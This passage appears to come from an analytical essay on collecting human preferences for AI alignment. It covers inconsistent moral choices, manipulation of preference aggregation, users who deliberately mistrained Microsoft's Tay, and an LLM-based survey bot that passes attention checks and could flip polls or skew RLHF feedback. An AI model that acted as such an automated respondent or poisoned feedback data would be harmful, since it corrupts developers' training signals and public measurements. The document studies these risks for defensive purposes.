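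Choices can be unreliable too. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 cases, six of which were repeated in every session with the patients and their features in a different order. Thirty people took part in one study and 82 in another, each attending up to ten sessions in two weeks.

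In the larger study, participants gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time when nearly everyone agreed on which patient should get the kidney, but only 86% to 88% of the time in the three controversial cases. Accidental choices can't explain much of this inconsistency, because participants had to confirm each choice and changed it at that point less than 2% of the time. Answers varied more when participants found a case difficult. Since the patients were fictional, participants had nothing obvious to gain by changing their answers.

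Inconsistent answers make a population look more evenly divided than it is. In one of the controversial cases, 63% of the choices favoured the first patient. If every participant had a settled preference but chose the other patient 14% of the time, about 68% would have preferred the first patient, since 0.68 × 0.86 + 0.32 × 0.14 = 0.63. An analyst can estimate and correct this error when participants answer the same question more than once, but adding respondents would not remove it.

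This correction assumes that people's preferences stay the same. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) question that assumption in *Moral Change or Noise?*, which repeated the kidney study with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants departed from their usual answer 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the case. Some people seemed to consider fewer of the patients' features as the sessions went on, while others varied without any clear pattern.

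A developer learning from such people would have to decide which of their conflicting answers to follow. If someone has thought about a case and changed her mind, her later answer is presumably the better guide, but not if her answer changed because she was tired. Keswani and colleagues stress that a person's choices alone don't show why they changed. They also found that models trained on the answers of less stable participants made more errors predicting those participants' choices, and that these errors increased over time.

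Ratings of chatbots are inconsistent in a similar way. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for similar items that the same annotator had scored at least 15 points apart. They found such pairs across widely used datasets and conclude that the typical annotator is inconsistent, not just a careless few. A developer who compared one person's answers before and after announcing what the answers would affect would therefore see many changes unrelated to strategy. Comparing two randomly assigned groups avoids this problem, because both groups' answers contain about the same amount of noise.

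### Organised campaigns

A result can also be manipulated even when every real respondent answers honestly. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, uses "manipulation" for any action that changes a society's combined values in a way that suits the person doing it. This includes misreporting one's own preference, but also interfering with whose values count, how those values are measured or how they are combined.

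Developers might skew the results while designing the system by including only groups likely to agree with them, asking loaded questions, or drawing the boundaries between groups so that one side wins, as politicians do with electoral districts. Once the system is running, outsiders can try to change the population. Baum's most extreme example is an AI that follows the values of everyone alive, which would give a ruthless group a reason to kill its opponents.

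The median rule does not protect against changes in who answers. Suppose 600 of 1,000 respondents have an ideal point of 0.65 and 400 have one of 0, so the median is 0.65. If a screening question excludes 201 of the 600, the median falls to 0. The same happens if an organiser adds 201 false accounts that report 0. No real respondent has lied in either case, and neither change gives them a reason to.

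Baum does not consider every such influence wrong. Teaching ethics changes people's values, for instance, and few would object to it. Designers therefore need a standard for which influences are acceptable. Deriving that standard from the combined values would be circular, because those values depend on which influences the designers have already allowed. Baum suggests that designers who find this too difficult could choose an ethical framework that doesn't depend on combining people's values.

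Organised campaigns have distorted public consultations on other subjects. In 2021 the New York attorney general reported that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments sent to a US regulator about internet rules in 2017 were fake. Broadband companies funded a campaign that produced 8.5 million of them, and a college student submitted 7.7 million opposing the companies' position.

People have also intentionally mistrained a deployed AI system. Microsoft released the chatbot Tay on Twitter in 2016 to learn from its conversations with users. As Treiman and colleagues recount, users intentionally taught it to produce racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft shut it down within 16 hours. It is hard to say whether these users were misreporting their preferences, because some may have wanted an offensive chatbot and others may have enjoyed causing trouble. Either way, their messages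 did not show what most users wanted.

### Automated respondents

A campaign to manipulate a survey no longer needs many people to fill it in. In 2025 the political scientist Sean Westwood described an automated survey respondent based on a large language model. It kept a consistent invented identity, remembered its earlier answers and wrote in a style that suited its persona's education. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 trials of standard attention checks. Westwood also calculated that between 10 and 52 automated responses would have been enough to change which candidate led in each of seven national polls before the 2024 US presidential election, when the race was very close.

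This shows what automated respondents can do, but not how common they are. Measurements from online panels mostly concern people who get help from AI. Simone Zhang, Janet Xu and AJ Alvero reported in 2025 that about a third of the participants they surveyed on an online platform had used a language model to help answer open-ended questions. That figure depends on people admitting it. Ellis and Huang instead checked whether participants had pasted text into their instructions and excluded 23 people for doing so, about 8% of those who had written something informative. But pasted text may not come from an AI, and people can retype an AI's answer. These figures don't measure how many accounts run without a person.

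Detection is probably even harder in the surveys that matter most for RLHF, where respondents choose between two replies or move a slider. These responses leave almost nothing to examine, unlike open answers, which have a style and vocabulary.

The kind of error an automated account causes depends on its owner's motive. Someone who runs 100 accounts to collect participation fees doesn't care how the assistant behaves, so the errors aren't strategic. The answers may all resemble the language model's usual answer, which would make the population look more united than it is, as happened when researchers simulated an American election survey. If the owner instead wants to change the assistant, all the accounts can be made to exaggerate in the same direction. In both cases, the developer trains an AI partly on another AI's output while believing it is human opinion.

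### Deployed surveys and feedback systems

No published study appears to have tested directly whether people exaggerate in a deployed alignment survey or feedback system. The Collective Constitutional AI project told all its participants that their input would shape a chatbot, so it had no comparison group that believed otherwise. Companies also collect ratings from chatbot users, but a rating alone can't show whether the user meant it or hoped to influence future replies.

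A developer could run such a test without deceiving anyone. It could randomly assign respondents to the mean rule or the median rule, explain the rule to them, and then draw one group by lot and adopt its result. It would be better to compare the share of reports at either end of the scale than the average reports, which might be the same even if many people exaggerated, because exaggerations toward more and less caution could cancel out. If 20% of reports were at the ends under the median rule and 25% under the mean rule, the developer would need about 1,100 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The two groups together would have roughly twice as many people as took part in Collective Constitutional AI.
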